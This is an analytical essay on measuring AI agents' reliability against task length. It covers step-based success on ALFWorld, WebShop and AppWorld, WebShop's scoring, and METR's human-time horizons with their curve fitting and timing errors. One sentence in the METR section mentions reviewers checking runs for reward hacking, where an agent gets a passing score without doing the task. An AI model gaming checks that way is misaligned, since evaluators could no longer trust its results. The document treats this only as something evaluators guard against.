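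*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes a log in which an agent takes 50 steps on the simple task of putting toilet paper on its holder. For 46 steps in a row, it walks between a countertop, a toilet and the empty holder and learns nothing new. Another agent opens a cabinet at step 4, finds the toilet paper and finishes at step 7. In WebShop, by contrast, buying the wrong product ends the run at once, so a failure can be as short as a success.

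### A misleading reliability per step

The constant-reliability formula seems to offer a common scale. If an agent's success rate is *S* and its average run takes *L* steps, its per-step reliability would be

*p* = *S*^(1/*L*).

| Model | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.939 |

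Taken literally, these figures mean Qwen3.8-27B makes a fatal error at 8% of its steps in WebShop and 1% in ALFWorld.

The AppWorld results show why this calculation doesn't work. GPT-5.4-mini completes slightly more tasks than Qwen3.8-27B and takes little more than half as many steps, yet its calculated reliability is lower. The formula spreads an agent's failures over all its steps, so an agent that takes more steps to achieve the same success rate looks more reliable. A higher step limit has the same effect. If Ma and colleagues had allowed 100 steps in ALFWorld and Qwen3.8-27B's failed runs had continued for another 50 without succeeding, its calculated reliability would have risen from 0.990 to 0.993, and its apparent error rate would have fallen by almost a third.

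Steps also differ in how much they affect success. Between 41% and 60% of the ALFWorld steps that Ma and colleagues recorded were "go to" commands, which rarely do harm. WebShop runs follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, selecting options and buying, so most of the risk lies in a few choices. An agent that browses without error but picks the wrong product 58% of the time will succeed 42% of the time, whether it takes 5 steps or 25.

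An early result fits this explanation. Extra training roughly halved the average length of runs by Yao and colleagues' WebShop model. If the model's reliability per page had stayed the same, its success rate would have risen from 29% to about 53%, but it hardly changed.

Repeated runs also suggest that some WebShop failures are not random slips, which would tend to make ten runs of the same task go wrong in different places. Ma and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the same action when it reached the same situation in different runs. On some WebShop tasks that an agent failed all ten times, its actions were highly consistent, so it was repeating the same wrong choice. The rank correlation between consistency and success was 0.25 to 0.40 in WebShop, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 in ALFWorld.

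### Why WebShop scores are low

One explanation is that the agent has to pick exactly the right product and options. Yao and colleagues tested this with two programs that used the request itself as the search query. The first bought the top result without selecting any options and succeeded 9.6% of the time. The second, the exhaustive program that knows the scoring rule, succeeded 85.4% of the time. Better choices therefore added 76 percentage points with the search unchanged. Using a human expert's last query instead added only another 2.4 points.

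Agents had particular trouble matching the requested options. A model trained to imitate people scored 45.2% on this, compared with 73.9% for human experts. Newer agents still have this problem. In *HarnessX* (2026), colour matching accounts for 17% of WebShop failures, including cases in which the agent treated "wine" and "red" as incompatible.

Another explanation is strict scoring. WebShop scores a purchase as

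*r* = *t* × (*a* + *o* + *c*) / (*A* + *O* + 1),

where *A* and *O* are the numbers of attributes and options requested, *a* and *o* are the numbers matched, *c* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and *t* is lower if the product is of the wrong type. A run counts as a success only if *r* is exactly 1. In one request, a shopper wants black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather, with puffy soles and a price under $90. The scoring rule looks for the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole", which the agent never sees as a list. An agent that buys the right pair in the wrong colour scores 0.75 and fails.

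Near misses like these explain some agents' failures much better than others'. The table gives the average score of failed runs, calculated from the success rate and overall average score, for Yao and colleagues' human experts and three models that Han and colleagues tested.

| Shopper | Success rate | Average score | Average score of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 59.6% | 82.1 | 56 |
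| 7B model trained on WebShop | 79.4% | 89.4 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, not trained on WebShop | 29.0% | 39.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, not trained on WebShop | 49.2% | 54.0 | 9 |

The experts and the trained model typically failed by buying something close to the request. The other two models scored few points on their failed runs. A poor purchase usually earns some points, if only for its price, while a run without a purchase earns none, so these models probably often bought nothing within their 15 steps. *HarnessX* describes the same behaviour in its early failures, where agents mostly kept rewording their searches or paging through results. More lenient scoring would barely raise the scores of such agents.

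The step limit may also explain why Qwen3.8-27B completed 42% of tasks in *GraphACM*, where it had 30 steps, but only 29% in the other study. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

People also find WebShop hard. In Yao and colleagues' study, the average participant succeeded 50% of the time and the experts 59.6%. Few people would lose track of the task over a dozen pages, so the failures are better explained by the difficulty of the choice, the strict scoring and, as Yao and colleagues suggest, a lack of patience. Success also depends on the shop. When workers tried 100 of the requests on real websites, they succeeded on 65% with Amazon and 40% with eBay.

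### Trained agents and the size of the shop

Agents trained on WebShop now do much better than the models in *GraphACM*. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate among recent studies, 82.6%. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by starting it near the end of successful runs and gradually moving the starting point earlier. *TSBPO* (2026), which uses a smaller Qwen model, comes close. The table also includes results from Han and colleagues and *AttnSR*.

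| Study | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% |
| *TSBPO* | 97.8% in seen rooms, 96.6% in unseen ones | 81.1% |
| Han and colleagues | 97.4% | 79.4% |
| *AttnSR* | 97.1% | 41.0% |

In the *GraphACM* tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 38 points lower in WebShop than in ALFWorld. For Du and colleagues' model, the gap was less than 14 points. The gap therefore depends heavily on what the agent has learned, so it is a poor measure of how much harder one environment is than the other.

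Agents and human experts may have searched different catalogues, so agents' higher scores on WebShop don't establish that they shop better. Yao and colleagues' human participants searched the full catalogue of 1.18 million products. Their published software loads only 1,000 products by default, and many researchers keep that setting. *TSBPO*, Liu and colleagues and *ECOS* (2026) all use the smaller catalogue. Du and colleagues describe WebShop as having more than 1.1 million products, but this describes the benchmark and doesn't establish which catalogue their agents searched.

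A small catalogue probably makes the task easier, because fewer similar products compete with the right one in the search results. It also contains fewer acceptable substitutes, which could partly offset this advantage. Running the same agent, and ideally the same people, with both catalogues would test this.

The catalogue might also explain why the *AttnSR* model, which does as well as the others in ALFWorld, completes only half as many WebShop tasks. Its failed runs average about 49 points, so it usually bought something close to the request. A choice among many similar products could produce this pattern, but so could less effective training.

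The test sets differ too. *TSBPO* uses 500 shopping requests with six runs each, *GraphACM* uses the first 200 requests, and *ECOS* draws 128 for each evaluation. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses 200 with a limit of only 10 turns. At a success rate of 80%, a single run on each of 128 requests has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. That is more than twice the gap between the three best WebShop results in the table.

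ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in rooms that agents have seen in training and 134 in rooms they haven't. According to the counts in *ECOS*, heating tasks make up 11% of the first set and 17% of the second. Han and colleagues measured a 70.7% success rate for Qwen3.8-27B on the first set, and Ma and colleagues measured 80.5% on the second. The mix of tasks can't explain the higher figure, because at the success rates Han and colleagues found for each type of task, the model would have scored about 68% on the second set. Some other difference between the two studies must account for more than 10 points, so a gap of that size between environments could also come from the test setup.

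### How long an ALFWorld run is

The average length of an ALFWorld run depends on the agent. Han and colleagues' trained 1.5B model averages 8.65 steps when it succeeds, far below the 21.7 to 33.2 steps in *GraphACM*. The *GraphACM* averages include failures, which explains part of the difference. But the 1.5B model fails only 3% of the time, so even if every failure lasted 50 steps, its average over all runs would be about 10, less than half of Qwen3.8-27B's average.

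The ratio of average step counts between environments also changes. Han and colleagues' successful runs average 5.13 steps in WebShop and 1.7 times as many in ALFWorld. For GPT-5.4-mini's runs in *GraphACM*, the ratio is 2.5. As agents improve, ALFWorld runs will tend to shorten more than WebShop runs, because weak agents waste up to 50 steps on each failure in ALFWorld. In WebShop, five steps is already the minimum for a product with two options.

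A graph of success against average run length would therefore show ALFWorld moving up and to the left as agents improve, even though its tasks stay the same length.

### Available actions, mistakes and guesses

Environments also differ in how many actions the agent can choose from. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, counted 3 to 10 available actions at a time in WebShop, 30 to 40 in ALFWorld and 400 to 600 in ScienceWorld. When choosing from a list of these actions, all 16 models they tested scored lower in WebShop than in ALFWorld, even though only the WebShop scores included partial credit. If longer lists made each step riskier, the WebShop scores should have been higher.

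How the environment presents the actions can reverse this order. Xu and colleagues also gave the models templates to fill in, such as "move [OBJ] to [OBJ]", instead of the complete list. Average success in ALFWorld fell by 33 points, while the average ScienceWorld score rose by 8. Claude 4 Sonnet dropped from 87% to 27% in ALFWorld but kept its score of 64 in WebShop. For this model, ALFWorld looked easier than WebShop with lists but harder with templates, although the tasks and their required lengths hadn't changed.

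Environments also differ in whether the agent can undo a mistake. An ALFWorld agent that puts down the wrong object can usually pick it up again and keep trying until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps. A WebShop agent can return to earlier pages, but it can't take back a purchase. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting a single difficult choice right, having three independent tries instead of one raises its chance of success to 94%.

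An agent also learns different things from extra steps in each environment. In ALFWorld, it doesn't know where objects are at first, but it will eventually find them if it keeps opening cabinets. In WebShop, the attributes used for scoring come from the product's title and description, so reading more pages helps, but no page confirms that a product has the right attributes.

Guessing succeeds more often in WebShop than in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the program that buys the first search result succeeds 9.6% of the time in three steps. In ALFWorld, an agent that picked at random from 35 actions at each step would produce a particular sequence of seven commands about once in 64 billion attempts. Other sequences also reach the goal, and the agent has 50 steps, but random choices would still rarely succeed. Correcting for lucky guesses would therefore lower WebShop's success rate further and widen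 the gap with ALFWorld.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare tasks that require the same number of steps. Buying a product with one option takes four steps in WebShop. Moving an object from one known place to another also takes four in ALFWorld: go to it, take it, go to the destination and put it down. This comparison no longer depends on how many steps the agent took. But any remaining difference in success would show only that four steps are riskier in one environment than in the other, not how success changes as tasks get longer. The two benchmarks also overlap only on short tasks, because a WebShop purchase would need five options to require eight steps.

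Another approach is to divide the agent's steps by a reference length, which removes the unit. Qwen3.8-27B's average WebShop run of 10.5 steps is 2.1 times the five-step minimum for a product with two options, but only 0.9 times the 11.3 pages that experts visited. Whether the runs look wasteful or efficient therefore depends on the reference. Reference lengths would have to come from the same kind of source in every environment, and even then the ratio would measure wasted effort, not reliability.

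Comparing slopes is more promising. Researchers would measure how success falls with required length within each environment and compare the falls. This cancels out anything that makes every task in an environment harder by the same factor. Suppose the agent has a chance *q* of getting some part of the task right that doesn't depend on length, such as understanding what the shopper wants, and a reliability *p* at each of *H* steps. Its success rate is then

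*S* = *q* × *p*ᴴ, or ln(*S*) = ln(*q*) + *H* ln(*p*).

On a graph of ln(*S*) against *H*, the slope gives *p* and the intercept gives *q*. With *q* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.99, the agent completes 43% of five-step tasks and 41% of ten-step tasks. If we attributed every failure on the five-step tasks to errors in individual steps, we would predict 18% success on ten-step tasks. A low success rate on short tasks, like WebShop's, can therefore occur even when individual steps are very reliable.

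The slopes need to be on a logarithmic scale. Suppose doubling the length lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 81% in one environment and from 50% to 25% in another. The drops are 9 and 25 points, but both are exactly what constant reliability predicts when *q* is 1, because doubling the length then squares the success rate.

Slopes still can't separate the effect of length from that of other differences between long and short tasks within an environment. They are also hard to measure when success rates are near 100%. In ALFWorld, *AttnSR* completed 266 of 274 tasks and its closest rival completed 265, so there are hardly any failures from which to measure a decline.

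Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest matching environments by success rate instead, though they call the comparison tentative. In their hypothetical example, a model succeeds 60% of the time both on web tasks with an intrinsic horizon of 15 steps and on robot tasks with a horizon of 8. The constant-reliability formula then gives a reliability of 0.967 per web step and 0.938 per robot step. The lower figure for robots could mean that the model is worse at controlling them, or just that one robot step accomplishes more than one web step.

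The two lengths would still help someone decide how long a task to give the model in each environment. They could also show whether models are improving at the same rate in both. If a newer model reached 60% at 30 web steps and 16 robot steps, both lengths would have doubled, whatever a step means in either environment. The tasks, available actions and scoring rules would have to stay the same between measurements.

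## Human working time as the measure of task length

Steps differ between environments, but researchers can time a person doing a task in any of them. METR uses this human working time to measure AI progress. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR's January 2026 task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

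METR measures the length of a task by hiring professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

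METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and tokens, and scores each run as pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted success rate is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

This is a logistic curve when task length is on a logarithmic scale. METR fits two values to the agent's results, the 50% horizon *h* and the exponent β, which sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the result.

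Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, shows how this works. In a technical note from March, METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Solving for β gives

β = ln(4) / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.6.

The whole curve follows from *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6.

| Human working time | Predicted success |
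|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

In the formula, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.6), or about 0.66, whether the length goes from one minute to two or from 10 hours to 20.

Because the curve has only two adjustable values, results on very short tasks affect predictions for very long ones. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The original curve was shallow partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a shallower curve stays above 50% at longer task lengths.

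In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability.

### Growth up to November 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the larger set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

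| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, earliest version tested | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows predate March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so raised their 50% horizons. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, because the suite has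 few very long tasks and the best models can already do most of them.

By May, the suite had few useful tasks left for the strongest models, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty also affects forecasts. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four models of growth to the same data. They fit about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

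METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

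Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easier when software can check the answer, as in coding and maths.

METR's older time horizons describe only work that a program can score, because METR chose tasks of that kind. When its researchers instead judged the overall quality of the work, agents did substantially worse.

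### What an hour of work includes

Human working time avoids several problems with counting steps. Two benchmarks can use the same unit even if one accepts mouse clicks and the other accepts whole programs. The measured length doesn't change when an agent is given larger actions or takes unnecessary steps. Nobody has to decide which of many correct solutions to count, since the people METR times can each solve the task in their own way. The measure is also useful to an employer who wants to know what work an agent could take over.

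Human working time mixes length with difficulty. Suppose one programmer spends two hours making the same simple change in 200 files, and another spends two hours finding a bug that takes a single line to fix. An agent has 200 chances to make a mistake on the first task, while the second may have only one hard problem to solve. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of how long an agent can work. If success falls as human time rises, the cause could be the number of steps, the difficulty of individual steps, or both.

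Agents also take fewer actions than people to do the same work. They are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours, and the horizon can't be converted into a number of steps. *Beyond pass@1* found that the number of steps per hour of human work differs even between document and software tasks.

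The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's participants haven't seen the project before, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who maintains a program every day might take 20 minutes to fix a problem that would take a newcomer two hours. A two-hour horizon based on newcomers' times would then correspond to only 20 minutes of the maintainer's work.

### Three curves and the 99% horizon

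METR chose the logistic curve as a convenient description, but other curves correspond to different ideas about how agents fail. Ord's constant hazard of 2025 applies per minute of human working time instead of per step. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the success rate is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times when the risk of death changes with age. Zhao gives its formula as

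*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale and κ, the shape, sets how the hazard changes. The hazard at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(κ−1). It is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found shapes between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard four hours into a task would be 57% of the hazard one hour in. Ord accepted this evidence in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard.

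The next table compares curves that all pass through 50% at 12 hours.

| Curve | Success at 24 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 27% | 3 hours 24 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 35% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 40% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 20 seconds |

The 99% horizons in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 17, which would rise to nearly 20 if the shape were 0.59 instead of 0.6. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With a Weibull curve of shape κ, the fraction is (1/69)^(1/κ), or about 1/1,160 when κ is 0.6. If the hazard starts high and then falls, much of the risk comes in the first minutes, so only very short tasks are safe. The logistic curve is even flatter on short tasks, which widens the gap to a factor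 of 31.

The curves' predicted success rates are much closer. On a 10-minute task, the constant-hazard curve predicts 99% success, the flatter Weibull curve 95% and the logistic curve 93%. An evaluator would need hundreds of runs on many such tasks to tell these apart, and one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate permits. For these reasons, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons.

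The existing results also don't clearly favour one curve. METR fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out, then tested how well it predicted the agent's success on that family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, which suggests that the data barely support a separate steepness for each model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly found that exponential and logistic curves ranked models almost identically on a set of maths and programming problems.

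### Why the hazard appears to fall

In controlled experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval, the chance of a first error stayed almost flat or rose as the task went on. This is evidence against a falling hazard, which would make long tasks safer than they look because an agent that had survived the first hour would already be past most of the risk.

Mixed difficulty could reconcile these results, since it makes the pooled hazard fall even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards to see how strong the effect can be. A Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a shape parameter of 0.53, below Hamilton's range for leading models. The pooled shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks, so a pooled value of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising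 hazard within tasks.

In METR's data, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. It succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome, while a fit that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

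These repeated runs also allow a rough version of Zhao's test. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two runs of the same task should both succeed as often as one run on a task twice as long. Suppose that GPT-5 always completes a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never completes another third and completes each of the rest half the time. Two runs then both succeed 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 42% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The logistic curve through its 50% and 80% horizons predicts 36% success at 4 hours 34 minutes, twice the 50% horizon.

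GPT-5 therefore does slightly worse on the longer tasks than it would under a constant hazard. Under a falling hazard, its success rate would be above 42%. The comparison is crude, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will complete all six runs about half the time, so GPT-5 may have some chance of failing tasks it always completed. But the direction matches what Zhao found for five leading models, including GPT-5, on the older suite.

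Zhao also checked whether runs that METR started together might have failed together because of a shared technical fault. Such failures would make outcomes look more consistent and make the hazard appear to rise. The result for the five models held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The evidence from the newer suite is weaker. Nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all suitable tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. Smaller samples, errors in the estimated times, or differences between the kinds of task could explain the change.

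The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a simpler check. It is 0.32 if every task has the same constant hazard. Zhao shows that if a logistic curve gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, the hazard within tasks could still be constant, with difficulty varying between tasks. Above 0.25, a mixture of constant hazards can't produce the curve, and in Zhao's model the hazard within tasks must rise. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

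| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older suite | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, as METR reported it in 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.6, real results | 719 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | Just over 2 hours | About 0.23 |

The ratio depends too much on the fitting method to settle the question. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 implies a ratio of 0.29, which is on the other side of the threshold from METR's 2025 figures. Part of the difference probably comes from the mistake that made curves shallower, which METR later corrected. For Opus 4.6, a few failures on very easy tasks cut the ratio by more than half.

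Mixed difficulty is therefore enough to explain why the hazard seems to fall, and the repeated runs provide no evidence that it really falls within tasks. They don't prove that it rises either, because longer tasks may be harder for agents from the start. METR also counts runs as successes when the agent repaired its own errors, so a failure there is different from a first wrong sum in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. An agent could make more errors as it went on and still have a flat hazard of final failure if it became better at repairing them.

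The uneven difficulty also gives the 80% horizon two meanings. It can be the length at which an agent completes 80% of all runs on a varied set of tasks, which is what METR reports, or the length at which the agent completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time. If an agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task, it would always complete a typical one up to its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would then be 70 minutes under the first meaning and 12 hours under the second. Moss's statistical model, which gives every task its own difficulty, likewise changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

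### Errors in the human times

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and METR estimated the rest. The horizons of the strongest models depend heavily on these tasks.

METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take anywhere from two to 32 hours. A single person's measured time is also uncertain, with about 80% of such times within a factor of three of the true length. Averaging the times of several people reduces this error, but many long tasks have no measured times.

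Random errors in the human times also bias the results, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero error. With this correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes. METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction also raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.17, so some of the apparent fall in the hazard may come from timing errors.

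Estimates can be too low as well as too high. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take an average of 12.5 hours, but analysts took an average of more than 18 hours to do them. The estimates assumed familiar routines and left out some of the work of meeting the scoring criteria and preparing presentations.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

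Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, METR records its length as three hours. Including the failures increases the measured length, so any agent that completes the task gets credit for a longer one.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that makes every task 50% too long raises all horizons by the same proportion and leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would matter more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do.

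The choice of tasks causes at least as much uncertainty as the timing. When METR moved to its newer task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For Opus 4.6, leaving out METR's public tasks cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from five AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

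### Whether equal times mean equal difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to all 26 models at once. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

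Their fit predicted success on unseen task families better than the best of METR's logistic versions on all 12 measures they tried, although some of the differences were small. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same curve. The flat region therefore matters more for interpreting past progress than for estimating current horizons. But the relationship may bend again beyond the range of the existing tasks, and a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

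Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on a scale with no unit of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved fit did. So METR's chart may track general progress on its tasks well even where its hours and minutes are wrong.

Human time could be predicted from a task's difficulty instead of measured. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures, uses METR's tasks to relate difficulty to human time, and then predicts times for benchmarks without human timings. This would help when tasks are too long to time many people doing them. But a task would then count as long because models fail at it, so its predicted length couldn't be independent evidence that models fail more on longer tasks.

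Outside software, human time is sometimes a poor guide to difficulty. METR found that horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. On tasks that involve understanding videos, METR found only a weak correlation between the time people needed and whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that also found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work.
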